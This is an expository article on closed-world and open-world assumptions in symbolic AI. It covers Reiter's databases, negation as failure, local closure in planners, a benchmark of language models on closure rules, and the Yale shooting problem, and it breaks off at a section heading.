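# Closed-world assumptions in symbolic AI and the problem of unknown unknowns

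## What closed and open worlds are, and what counts as an unknown unknown

A symbolic AI system represents knowledge as explicit statements and draws conclusions from them using rules of logic. Because a finite set of statements cannot cover everything about the world, the system's builders have to decide how it should treat whatever is left out. Under the closed-world assumption, the system treats a statement as false if it cannot derive it. Under the open-world assumption, the system treats a statement as unknown if it can neither prove nor refute it.

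The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* gives the example of a program that picks holidays. Whoever supplies the data marks a resort if it is on the beach and writes nothing if it is not. Under the closed-world assumption, the program concludes that an unmarked resort is away from the beach. Under the open-world assumption, it could not conclude this, so someone would have to enter "not on the beach" for every inland resort. The closed-world assumption saves a lot of labour, but it requires the program to have every relevant fact about the world. If a clerk forgets to mark a seafront resort, the program lists it as inland and gives no warning that an entry is missing.

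In logical terms the assumption turns "if" into "if and only if". Suppose the program has rules by which each of the conditions b₁ to bₙ makes a statement a true. The rules alone say only that

b₁ ∨ … ∨ bₙ → a

(the sign ∨ means "or"). The closed-world assumption adds the converse, that a is true only if one of the listed conditions holds:

a ↔ b₁ ∨ … ∨ bₙ

Under the closed-world assumption, a program treats a statement as false if no rule or entry supports it. The assumption therefore amounts to a claim that somebody has listed every way the statement could be true, and the program cannot check that claim by computation. Raymond Reiter's formal definition, written for databases in the late 1970s, relies on the same claim about missing entries.

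### Vocabulary, and two kinds of unknown

Neither assumption changes a system's vocabulary, meaning the objects, categories, properties and actions that it can represent. The holiday program has terms for beaches, bays, cities and swimming, but none for jellyfish. Under the open-world assumption, it could answer "unknown" about whether a hotel stands on the beach, but not about jellyfish, because it has no way to represent the question. People who work on machine learning often use "open world" differently, to mean an environment full of things the system has never encountered. A program can fail in such an environment even if it follows the open-world assumption strictly. Creighton (2018), in *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World*, uses "closed world" in a similarly loose way, for an environment with a fixed number of variables.

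Learned systems also have vocabularies, although nobody writes them down as words. An image classifier's vocabulary consists of its output categories and the visual features it learned in training. Much of the framework used here comes from *AI in Open Worlds* (2024), a talk by Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University. Dietterich argues that supervised deep learning acquires only the features it needs to separate the classes it was given.

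A known unknown is something the system can represent but whose value it lacks. An unknown unknown is an aspect of the world that the system's model does not represent. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrases famous at a press briefing on 12 February 2002; *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) prints the remark in full. Rumsfeld was talking about what people know, while *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) applies the terms to computers. In that paper, known unknowns are the uncertain matters a computer can reason about explicitly, and unknown unknowns are whatever its models fail to capture.

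A probabilistic model can account for known unknowns and still fail because of an unknown unknown. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary universe of two planets. An astronomer could model it with Newton's laws, or could record positions for a long time and build a table of how often each planet appears in each place. If the planets are lumpy rather than smooth, the Newtonian model will be somewhat off, and better data on their mass will improve it. If the table rests on few observations, more observations will improve it. These are known unknowns, which Gansch and Adee call epistemic uncertainty. But if a third planet that nobody had noticed starts to pull on the other two, the table fails as badly as the Newtonian model, because it assigns probabilities only to the positions of two planets. The astronomer then has to rewrite the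 model. Gansch and Adee call this ontological uncertainty, and they say the border between the two kinds is blurred. Their rule of thumb is that epistemic uncertainty is about how accurate a model is, and ontological uncertainty is about whether it is the right model.

A learning system may assign high confidence to an input outside its vocabulary. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* summarises this as "uncertain is not unknown". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives a driving example. If too few people in the training images wear yellow, a car's vision system may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. The same system may classify the yellow tape around an emergency scene as a harmless strip of plastic, with little to signal an error because it already has a category for such strips.

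A mistake in a model is not an unknown unknown on the definitions used here. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) considers an agent whose model gives missiles a maximum range of 50 km, and asks whether a missile that flies 51 km counts as novel. The agent can represent a range of 51 km, so the only problem is that its model has the wrong number. Dietterich likewise separates robustness to errors in a model from robustness to what the model omits. The closed-world assumption blurs this distinction because it turns the omission of a fact that the vocabulary can express into an error. The forgotten beach entry, for example, became a false statement that the program treats like any other.

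### Unknown to the system, unknown to its designers

In a 2024 talk, Dietterich organized these ideas by drawing four nested regions, which he calls universes. The innermost is the task, the space of problems the system must handle to do its job. The next is the modeled universe, which contains everything the system's categories and features can represent. The known universe surrounds that and contains everything the system's designers know of. The outermost is the possible universe, which adds the presumably unlimited possibilities that nobody on the team has thought of.

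An unknown unknown is anything outside the modeled universe for the system, and anything outside the known universe for the designers. Some things are in the known universe but not the modeled one, so the designers could have told the system about them but did not. Jellyfish are an example, since anyone who builds a holiday program has heard of them.

Models leave things out partly because nobody can include everything. Dietterich points to the qualification problem, long known in AI research: no one can list all the conditions that could stop an action from working. To start, a car needs fuel, a charged battery and sound parts, but it also needs a tailpipe with no potato in it. The related ramification problem is that no one can list all of an action's consequences, while the frame problem concerns how to state what an action leaves unchanged. Dietterich also argues that a complete model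 would be a bad idea even if somebody could write one. In machine learning, the error rate grows roughly with the complexity of the model divided by the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an enormous number of examples to perform well. Some omissions are therefore sensible choices, which makes them harder to criticize afterwards.

The gap between the modeled universe and the known one has been narrowing. Dietterich draws the two as almost the same size for foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad data, though he cautions that their learned knowledge may be unreliable. His example is the Onewheel, an electric board that balances on a single wheel. It would still be new to a model that had never seen one, but the model should have features rich enough to represent it and distinguish it from every object it knows. This is progress on the system's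 side of the problem, but it doesn't make the possible universe any smaller.

The drawing simplifies practice in at least two ways. First, a network trained on a large part of the internet may well represent things that no member of the design team has heard of, in which case the modeled universe extends beyond the known one. Second, the innermost region shows the task as the designers describe it, but in use the task may extend beyond the model, and the system then meets things it cannot represent while doing what its owners asked.

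Other writers define unknown unknowns by what a system's designers anticipated. In *Analogue-digital systems with modes of physical behaviour* (2014), a known unknown is an event that the designers expected and wrote software to handle, such as another car joining a robot race after the start. An unknown unknown is an event that they neither expected nor wrote software for. These definitions leave out events that the designers expected but wrote no software for. The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 also takes the designers' point of view, classifying driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. As *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes it, the goal is to make the set of unknown hazardous scenarios as small as possible.

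*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) drops both points of view and defines novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent has experienced. A tester can then give two different agents the same novelty and compare them fairly. But this definition doesn't measure how well prepared a particular agent is, which is what matters when asking what a system's model leaves out. "Unknown unknown" is therefore used here from the system's point of view. Whether the designers were also ignorant is a separate and often more interesting question in each case.

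### What a model can leave out

Some omissions are much harder to repair than others. The holiday program can illustrate six, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Left out | In the holiday program | What a repair takes |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Nobody entered that a hotel stands on the beach | One more entry |
| A cause | Sewage closes a beach to swimmers, but the program's rules connect swimming only with bays and cities | A new rule, and often new terms to state it in |
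| An object | A hotel opened last month and is in no list | A way to notice that the world holds more things than the model counts |
| A category | A hotel ship is neither on the beach nor away from it | A new class, examples of it, and changes to every rule that assumed two classes |
| A rule of the environment | A new law makes beaches private, so a hotel on the beach no longer brings access to it | Evidence that past experience has stopped being a guide, and then fresh learning |
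| A hazard | A current off one beach drowns swimmers, and the program ranks beaches by convenience | Knowledge of which conditions do harm, preferably before they do it |

We can use this list to compare the cases that follow, from the airline database to aircraft certification. Its order is a rule of thumb, and a subtle missing cause can easily be worse than an obvious missing category. Dietterich gives the order some support. He considers a novel category easy to repair, because engineers can collect examples and retrain the system. He considers a novel hazard harder, because they may have to define new variables and add sensors before the system can represent the danger.

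SAIL-ON, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, produced a similar ladder. *NovPhy* (2023) lists its levels as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. Molineaux and colleagues note that the programme's scientists had defined these levels only informally, and *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* acknowledges that some novelties fit several levels and that the ladder may not cover every one. Both cautions also apply to the six rows above. The SAIL-ON ladder has no separate level for hazard, since it grades what has changed rather than whether anyone gets hurt. Hazard has a row here because several of the cases involve injury or death.

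### Hazard, assurance and the central question

A hazard is a condition likely to lead to harm, which Dietterich represents as a region in the space of possible states. To design for safety, engineers define the task and operating conditions, list the known hazards, put a margin of safety around each, and find the best way of operating that stays outside those margins. They treat a condition that is absent from the hazard list as safe, much as the holiday program treats an unmarked hotel as inland. Dietterich calls the resulting design robust yet fragile, because optimising for cost or weight pushes it towards the limits set by the listed hazards, and an unlisted hazard may lie just beyond them.

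Assurance is justified confidence, given before or during use, that a system is safe enough. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines it as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will do what it should without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope". A human pilot can stay within that scope by deciding that the weather is too bad to fly, but a machine with no human in charge has to detect for itself that it has left its scope, and the cause may be something it cannot represent. Koopman and Widen therefore want to remove the restriction to a given environment from the definition of a safety case, the structured argument by which a developer shows that a system is safe.

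The central question is whether engineers can solve the problem of unmodeled situations or whether it limits what anyone can assure. This combines two questions, whether a system can cope with a situation that nobody modeled and whether anyone can show in advance that it will cope often enough.

A system's ability to handle threats it has no accurate model of does not always match whether it has been certified safe. Dietterich observes that living things survive such threats. They do so without anyone having certified them beforehand. A machine confined to a fenced, thoroughly surveyed yard might pass every safety review and still be useless outside it.

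Safety is also hard to show in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, explain that an argument that goes through the hazards one by one proves its conclusion only if there is also evidence that the list is complete. They do not require certainty, and a safety argument can survive doubts that have been examined and consciously accepted. But by their standard, belief in safety is no longer justified if there may be doubts that nobody knows about. It is hard to see how a car on public roads could ever fully meet that condition. Koopman and Widen add that road hazards may be heavy-tailed, with a great many kinds that each occur very rarely, so developers could remove every hazard they have found and still leave substantial risk from the rest. ISO 21448 allows for improvement after release but presumes that the risk is already acceptable on the first day. UL 4600, a standard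 for autonomous vehicles, accepts that this expectation may be quite uncertain and requires developers to keep measuring safety after release. Gansch and Adee also trust monitoring in the field more than built-in tolerance, because developers can design tolerance using only what they already know.

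## An airline database that treats missing entries as false

Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) introduces the closed-world assumption with an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If the database has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, Reiter concludes that it does not.

People reading an airline timetable assume, without thinking about it, that a flight that isn't listed doesn't exist. A program that answers questions by logical deduction needs an extra rule to draw the same conclusion, because in ordinary logic nothing follows from a missing entry. Reiter states that rule exactly and works out when adding it to a database doesn't create a contradiction.

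### Who does not teach B?

To show how the two assumptions differ, Reiter uses a small database with four teachers (a, b, c and d), three students (A, B and C) and four entries that record who teaches whom.

| Teacher | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | teaches | teaches | |
| b | | teaches | |
| c | | | teaches |
| d | | | |

Anyone looking at the table would say that teachers c and d do not teach B, but a program using the open-world assumption returns an empty list when asked which teachers do not teach B. The database holds only positive facts, and none of them proves that c does not teach B, so the program treats "c teaches B" as unknown. To get the expected answer, someone would have to enter a negative fact for each of the eight empty cells.

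Under the closed-world assumption, the program behaves as if somebody had already entered them. If the database consists only of plain entries, every empty cell counts as a negative fact. This simple reading fails once the database also contains rules. In another of Reiter's examples, a parts inventory, one rule states that a company called Foobar supplies all widgets. No entry links Foobar with the widget w₁, but the rule implies that Foobar supplies it, so the program must not read the missing entry as a "no". Reiter therefore replaces "not in the database" with "not derivable from the database". If DB is the database, the set N of negated facts to add to it is

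N = { ¬P(t) : DB ⊬ P(t) }

P is any predicate, such as "teaches", and t is any list of named objects it could apply to, such as c and B. The symbol ¬ means "not", and DB ⊬ P(t) means P(t) cannot be derived from DB. A closed-world answer is whatever follows from DB and N together.

N would be far too large to write out for any real database, but Reiter proves that a program never needs to. As long as DB and N do not contradict each other, the program can split a question into simple positive ones, answer each from DB alone, and combine the results. To find who does not teach B, it finds the teachers who do, a and b, and removes them from the list of all teachers, leaving c and d. This also requires the list of teachers to be complete. If the school employs a fifth teacher whom nobody entered, that teacher will never appear in the answer, because N only contains statements about objects named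 in the database.

### What closure saves and what it presumes

The saving grows quickly with the size of the database. In an imaginary airline with 200 flights and 100 cities, each flight could connect any of 9,900 ordered pairs of cities. That makes 1,980,000 possible statements, of which only 200 are true if each flight serves one pair. A year after the report, Reiter wrote in *On Reasoning by Default* that "Most of what we know about any world is negative." His examples of negative facts that nobody would want to type in included that Air Canada does not fly directly from Toronto to Bombay.

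But Reiter writes in the 1977 report that leaving negative facts implicit "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If nobody knew whether a teaches C, an empty cell could no longer mean "no". The 1978 paper applies this to the airline. If nobody knows whether Air Canada flies directly from Vancouver to Chicago, the schedule has no way to record this known unknown. The entry is missing, so the program concludes, without grounds, that there is no such flight.

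Reiter thought most applications warranted the assumption. It is reasonable for an airline's own schedule, since the airline decides which flights exist. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) lists similar cases: a company's records of its employees and orders, students who must formally enrol, and membership of major sports leagues. In these cases an institution helps make the fact true by registering it, so gaps in the records should be fairly rare.

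The assumption is much riskier for facts that hold whether or not anyone writes them down. Razniewski and colleagues use a small biographical database that lists only one citizenship for Marie Curie, Polish. A closed-world program correctly answers "no" when asked whether she was an Australian citizen. It would also answer "no" if asked whether she was a French citizen, but she held French and Russian citizenship as well. Both answers rest on a missing entry, so the user cannot tell which one is correct.

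Closed-world conclusions are also provisional, because a new premise can remove an old conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. If someone enters the fact that c teaches B, for example, c drops out of the answer. Reiter describes a travel-planning program that assumes, when it has no other information, that a customer will start from Palo Alto. If the customer is starting from Los Angeles instead, the program has to find and undo the parts of the plan that relied on the assumption. Reiter proposes storing each derived fact together with the assumptions behind it. Without such a record, a clerk who adds a forgotten flight corrects the database but leaves in place whatever the program had already concluded from its absence.

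The 1978 paper describes the same pattern elsewhere in AI. For example, a program concludes that a dog is not a reptile because no link in its category hierarchy connects the two. Researchers had proposed a counterpart to this rule for the frame problem, in which a program assumes that everything stays as it was unless it can show that an action changed it.

### How closure can produce a contradiction

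Some databases are consistent until a program applies the closed-world assumption to them. Reiter's shortest example contains a single statement, that P is true of a or of b:

P(a) ∨ P(b)

The statement P(a) ∨ P(b) entails neither P(a) nor P(b), so closure adds both ¬P(a) and ¬P(b). Together, these additions contradict the original statement. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the program's answers become worthless.

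A more realistic database from earlier in the report would also become inconsistent under the closed-world assumption. It has four people, two cities, B and V, and a rule that everyone is in one city or the other. The entries place person a in B and person b in V, but give no location for c or d. Under the open-world assumption, a program can still answer that c is in B or V. Under the closed-world assumption, it also concludes that c is in neither city, which contradicts the rule. The contradiction is useful in a way, because it points to gaps in the table of locations.

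Reiter shows that a large class of databases avoids this trouble. A database is Horn (the name honours the logician Alfred Horn) if each of its statements, written as a list of alternatives joined by "or", has at most one alternative without a "not". In practice this allows three kinds of statement:

- facts, such as "flight 203 connects Toronto and Vancouver"
- rules with one conclusion, such as "if a flight goes from Boston to Los Angeles, it serves a meal"
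- prohibitions, such as "no block supports itself"

A Horn database has no rules whose conclusion is "this or that". Reiter proved that adding the negation of every basic fact a consistent Horn database cannot prove leaves it consistent. A Horn database without prohibitions, which Reiter calls definite, is always consistent, with or without those negations.

Reiter's report leaves out the proofs, but the reason a consistent Horn database stays consistent when closed is simple. Closing the database marks every derivable fact as true and everything else as false. If all the conditions of a rule are true, they are derivable, so its conclusion is also derivable and true, and the rule holds. Only derivable facts could break a prohibition, and in that case the database was already inconsistent before closure. The argument fails for rules that conclude "this or that", since neither alternative need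 be derivable by itself. The Horn condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Reiter says he knows of no exact description of the databases that stay consistent when closed.

The theorem rules out contradictions but not false answers. If a clerk deletes a real flight from a definite database, the database is still definite and consistent, but the program will answer that the flight does not exist. Prohibitions don't prevent this, because Reiter proves that they don't change the answers a consistent Horn database gives under closure. In the later paper, Reiter explains that prohibitions are useful for checking new entries. If the database records that one toy block supports another, and someone then enters the reverse, a rule that two blocks cannot support each other exposes the mistake. But only facts that are present can violate a prohibition, so prohibitions cannot reveal a missing entry.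 A "this or that" rule could reveal one, as it did for person c, but Horn databases exclude such rules.

### Negation as failure

Keith Clark's *Negation as Failure* (1978) starts from a procedure in which a program may infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. Reiter notes the link to PLANNER and PROLOG, two programming languages of the time in which "not" already meant "not provable". Clark justifies the procedure by what he calls the completed database. This treats the rules for each relation as its full definition, the same step from "if" to "if and only if" as in the holiday program. It also adds statements about equality, for example that different names refer to different things. Clark shows that negation as failure yields only negative facts that follow from the completed database.

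The two approaches usually agree, but they can give different answers when rules are circular. Suppose a database contains only two rules: Toulouse has a flight connection if Paris has one, and Paris has one if Toulouse does. Neither connection can be derived, so both are false under Reiter's definition. Clark's completed database implies only that either both cities have connections or neither does. A simple program searching for a proof would alternate between the rules forever and never reach the failure that would let it answer "no".

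### Closing only part of the world

Razniewski and colleagues call the open-world and closed-world assumptions extreme stances. If a database holds only positive facts, a program can never answer "no" under the open-world assumption and answers "no" too readily under the closed-world assumption. A compromise is to declare some parts of the database complete and leave the rest open. *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases* lists five formal versions of this idea, published between 1989 and 2005.

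Razniewski and colleagues call a database complete for a question if it returns the same facts as an ideal database containing every truth about the subject. They define recall as the fraction of those facts that the database returns. For Marie Curie's citizenships, the example database has a recall of one third. Outside evidence can sometimes establish completeness. If a reliable text gives the number of physics Nobel laureates as 218 and the database holds 218, a program can reject further candidates. For some properties, such as hobbies, no definite full list exists. Albert Einstein played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate should also count as hobbies, so nobody could truthfully call a list of his hobbies complete without first defining the term.

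*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes an early working system that used local closure to navigate computer files and the internet. The program, at the University of Washington, carried out requests such as sending the budget memos to "Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University). If it has only one Mitchell on record at CMU, it cannot conclude that there is only one, because its knowledge of people on the internet is bound to be very incomplete. It therefore runs a command called "finger", which looks up users by name. It stores the names returned, together with a note that it now has all the Mitchells at CMU.

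Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, explain how the program's planner, XII, handles such notes. Their main example is the Unix command "ls -a", which lists every file in a directory. After running it on a directory called /tex, the planner has the names of the files there and can also rule out any others. It cannot store each of those negative facts separately, because there are infinitely many names that are not in the directory. Instead it keeps two databases, one for facts marked true or false and one for declarations of completeness, such as "the first database contains every file in /tex". To check a statement, the planner goes through three steps:

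1. If the statement is in the database of facts, return the value stored there.
2. If it is not, but a declaration of completeness covers it, return "false".
3. Otherwise, return "unknown".

After listing /tex, the planner can answer that the directory contains no file called foo. It answers "unknown" if asked the same question about a directory it has not listed.

The planner also has to withdraw declarations that no longer hold. If it knows the length of every file in a directory and then compresses one of them, it no longer knows all the lengths, although it still knows all the names. If a file of unknown length is moved into the directory, the planner has to measure it before it can treat its knowledge of the lengths as complete again. Moving a file out doesn't affect whether that knowledge is complete.

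Golden and colleagues tested the planner on two sets of tasks, mostly finding and moving files, with and without local closure.

| Task set | Local closure | Plans examined | Steps executed | Processor time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 tasks, 13 of them solvable | with | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| | without | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14 tasks, all solvable | with | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| | without | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

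With local closure, the program either completed each task or recognised that it was impossible. Without it, the program exceeded the 100-second limit on eight tasks in the first set, which included impossible tasks, and on one in the second. If no file matches the request, a program that can never conclude that the file doesn't exist keeps searching. These small tests covered one kind of environment, and they measured efficiency rather than how often a declaration of completeness was wrong.

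*Knowing When to Yield (2026)* applies a similar rule to agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores through text. The agent may conclude that an object is not in a container only after it has inspected the container and received a complete list of the visible contents that does not include the object. It draws no conclusion about the rest of the house.

### When a declaration of completeness is false

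Local closure replaces a claim about the whole world with a smaller one that an observation can support, but the program still has to assume that the observation was exhaustive. On a Unix system, plain "ls" without the "-a" leaves out files whose names begin with a dot. If a programmer had mistakenly attached the declaration of completeness to that command, the planner would have concluded that those files did not exist. The search for Mitchell has a similar weakness, because "finger" reports only people in the records of the computer that answers the request. If the intended Mitchell is missing from those records and another Mitchell is present, the program will find exactly one match and could send the budget memos to the wrong person.

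A false declaration can also prevent its own correction. XII skips any observation whose result a declaration already covers, which accounts for most of its speed. If its list of files is wrongly declared complete, XII won't list the directory again, which is the one action that would reveal the missing file.

A true declaration can later become false. Golden and colleagues assume that the world changes more slowly than the planner works, so no hidden outside events spoil its information. On a shared computer, however, another user could add a file a second after the listing. The working program relaxed the assumption by giving facts and declarations expiry times and by recovering from errors caused by incorrect information. When a declaration expires, "false" goes back to "unknown". Someone still has to choose how long each declaration lasts by guessing how often things change.

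The problem is harder for robots, because a declaration of completeness may depend on a sensor. *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, by Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, describes open-world reasoning as necessary in most realistic robotics applications and offers an efficient way to combine it with local closure. But if a vision program lists the cars in view and the planner treats that list as complete, the planner will assume that any car the program missed does not exist. The documentation for "ls -a" specifies which files it will list, but no vision program can offer a comparable guarantee about cars.

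### ClosureBench: the same facts under three rules

Software agents built on large language models often consult records before they act, so they too must decide what a missing entry means. In *ClosureBench*, Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026) tested whether models follow an explicit instruction about how to treat missing information. They wrote 320 short scenarios in eight domains, including cloud computing, hospital access and university registration. They presented each scenario under an open-world rule, a closed-world rule and a local rule, keeping the facts and the question the same, for 960 questions in all. Under the local rule, missing information is false only for properties that the prompt lists as complete.

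In one scenario, a piece of software called Service F has passed its unit tests. A service may go into production if it has passed its tests and has deployment approval, but the record does not mention approval. When asked whether Service F may go into production, the correct answer is "unknown" under the open-world rule and "false" under the closed-world and local rules. The local rule gives "false" because the prompt lists permission to deploy among the complete properties.

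The correct answer depends on the rule in 192 of the scenarios. The other 128 are controls in which the facts alone determine the answer, so a model can get them right without using the rule. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore report a stricter score, core switch accuracy, which is the share of the 192 scenarios in which a model answers all three versions correctly. They ran six models three times each. The table gives average percentages, and its last two columns show accuracy under the local rule.

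| Model | All questions | Core switch | Local rule, property complete | Local rule, property open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6 | 78.5 | 57.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3 | 68.8 | 49.7 | 100.0 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 80.4 | 27.6 | 31.6 | 31.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 52.4 |

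The overall scores make most of the models look better than they are. A baseline that always treats missing information in the same way gets 70 per cent of the questions right, with a core switch accuracy of zero. Llama 4 Scout's 71.2 per cent is therefore barely better than ignoring the rule. The paper also reports a second fixed baseline with 90 per cent overall and zero core switch accuracy, which must be a mistake, because a system that never gets all three versions of a core scenario right can score at most 80 per cent overall.

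Three of the models, Mistral Medium and the two from DeepSeek, made errors under the local rule in one direction only. They always treated open properties as open, but often answered "unknown" about properties that the prompt had declared complete. This is the opposite of the airline database's error. Llama 4 Maverick answered nearly every question correctly, which suggests that the questions are clear and well within a language model's ability.

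Three extensions make the task more like an agent's decisions. In the first, the model must approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. When the closure rule called for a denial, Llama 4 Scout asked for more information 45.6 per cent of the time, and Mistral Medium and the DeepSeek models did so between 21 and 24 per cent of the time. In the second, the model has one source that is complete for certain properties and another that is only partial. Here DeepSeek V4 Flash did make the airline database's mistake, treating missing entries in the partial source as false in 29.7 per cent of the relevant cases. In the third, the set of complete properties changes over a three-turn conversation. When the set shrank but still covered the property in question, Llama 4 Scout switched from the correct answer, "false", back to "unknown" 97.3 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for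 DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Which error is worse depends on what the missing entry would have recorded. If it is an approval, a wrong "unknown" leads to an unnecessary question, while a wrong "false" blocks a deployment that someone may have approved. If it is a patient's allergy, a wrong "false" could lead an agent to allow a dangerous drug. ClosureBench does not measure this difference because it scores every wrong answer alike.

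Belardinelli and colleagues generated the questions from templates, which makes answers easy to check but limits the variety of language. The agents in the extensions use no real tools, and the six models include none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The prompt also specifies which properties are complete, whereas an agent consulting a real record usually has to work that out. *When Absence Is Evidence (2026)* comes closer to that situation by pairing the same question and facts with different coverage, described in ordinary language. Every declaration of completeness in ClosureBench is true by stipulation, so no question tests what a model does when a source labelled complete is missing an entry.

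## The Yale shooting problem and the frame problem

Reiter's airline database describes the world at a single moment. A program that plans has to work out what will be true after it acts, including everything that will stay the same. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found that this is surprisingly hard to express in logic, and they named the difficulty the frame problem. Researchers hoped to solve it with a closed-world assumption like Reiter's, but about change. In 1986 the Yale shooting problem, a short example about a gun, showed that the natural way of writing this assumption down did not give the expected answer.

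### How much an action leaves alone

McCarthy and Hayes described a changing world as a series of situations, each of which is a state of the world. When someone performs action a in situation s, the situation that follows is result(a, s). Facts such as whether a gun is loaded can be true in one situation and false in the next.

A programmer describes an action by writing rules for what it changes. For example, one rule might say that waking up makes John awake. If John then eats breakfast, ordinary logic does not determine whether he is still awake, because no rule connects breakfast with being awake. The programmer can add one, but will also need rules saying that breakfast does not change the weather, the colour of John's car or anything else the program might later need. Rules that say what an action does not change are called frame axioms. Brachman and Levesque (2003) give the example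 that dropping an object does not change its colour.

With A actions and F changeable facts, there are A × F pairs of action and fact. A typical action changes very little, so almost every pair needs a frame axiom stating that the action leaves the fact unchanged. A modest program with 100 actions and 1,000 facts has 100,000 pairs. If each action changes five facts, 99,500 pairs need frame axioms, and every new action adds nearly a thousand more. McCarthy and Hayes ran into this problem while formalising a phone call. They had rules for looking up a number and dialling it, but could not prove that the caller would still have a telephone after consulting the phone book.

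### Making change the exception

McCarthy's remedy used a general method for concluding that the known cases of something are the only ones. McCarthy (1980), in *Circumscription*, defines it for any sentence K that mentions a property P. Circumscribing P in K adds the following formula for every property Φ that the language can define:

[K(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

K(Φ) is the sentence K with Φ written in place of P, and ∀x means "for every x". If Φ satisfies K and everything with the property Φ has the property P, the formula implies that the two properties coincide. P therefore applies only to the things K requires it to apply to. In one of McCarthy's examples, K states that a, b and c are blocks. Let Φ be the property of being a, b or c. Φ satisfies K, and everything with the property Φ is a block, so a, b and c are the only blocks.

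The same idea can be stated in terms of models, which are ways the world could be that make all the sentences true. A model is minimal in P if there is no other model where P applies to only a proper subset of the same things. A conclusion follows from circumscription only if it holds in every minimal model. Versions of circumscription differ in what else may vary between the models being compared.

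Circumscription can handle "this or that" statements, which Reiter's closed-world assumption could not. If a program contains only the fact that a is a block or b is a block, circumscription yields the conclusion that either a is the only block or b is. Each possibility corresponds to a minimal model, and nothing in the program favors one over the other.

In McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, the property to minimize is abnormality. For the frame problem, a single rule then replaces the thousands of frame axioms:

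true(f, s) ∧ ¬abnormal(f, a, s) → true(f, result(a, s))

If a fact f is true in situation s, it stays true after an action a, unless f is abnormal with respect to a in s. A programmer records the exceptions, for example that being awake is abnormal with respect to falling asleep. Circumscription is supposed to make everything else normal.

### Load, wait, shoot

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, at Yale University, tested whether it does. Logicians had studied the technical properties of such systems in detail, while researchers with practical problems used default rules informally and hoped that the logic would support them. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, wrote out a very simple practical problem in full. Somebody loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots a person. Their axioms amount to this:

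1. The person is alive in the starting situation, S0.
2. Whenever somebody loads the gun, it is loaded afterwards.
3. If the gun is loaded, the person's being alive is abnormal with respect to a shot, and the person is dead after it.
4. A fact that is true before an event is true after it, unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that event.

No axiom makes anything abnormal with respect to waiting, so the gun should stay loaded and the person should die. But the axioms have two minimal models.

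| Situation | Intended model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | alive | alive |
| S1, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S2, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after the shot | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | Being alive, with respect to the shot | The gun's being loaded, with respect to waiting |

Working backwards from the end gives the rival model. Assume the shot is normal, so the person survives it. By axiom 3, the gun cannot have been loaded in S2. It was loaded in S1, so by axiom 4 its being loaded must have been abnormal with respect to waiting. This model satisfies every axiom, although nothing in the story explains how the gun became unloaded.

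Circumscription would rule out the rival model if another model's abnormalities were a proper subset of the rival's. The rival has only one abnormality among the story's three events, so only a model with none could rule it out. No such model exists, because if waiting is normal for the gun, the gun is still loaded in S2, and axiom 3 makes the shot abnormal. The intended model cannot be ruled out for the same reason. Neither model's set of abnormalities contains the other's, and counting abnormalities would not separate the models either, since each has one.

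The program can therefore conclude only what is true in both models, which is that the person is alive until the shot and alive or dead afterwards. The airline database gave a false "no" about a real flight, whereas this program gives no useful answer to a question that a child could answer. With Reiter's original rule, the program would do worse. The axioms imply that one of the two abnormalities occurs but not which, so the program would assume that neither does and contradict the axioms. Axiom 4 is also outside the safe Horn class, because it leaves open whether the fact persists or is abnormal.

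Hanks and McDermott found the same pair of outcomes in Reiter's default logic and in a logic that McDermott had helped to invent, and again when they described time in another way. Researchers already knew that default rules could conflict. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, a program told that Richard Nixon was both has no basis for concluding whether he was a pacifist. Leaving the question open seems reasonable there, because two different rules conflict. The shooting story has only one default rule, but its applications at different times conflict with one another, because the person cannot stay alive if the gun stays loaded.

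### Preferring late changes

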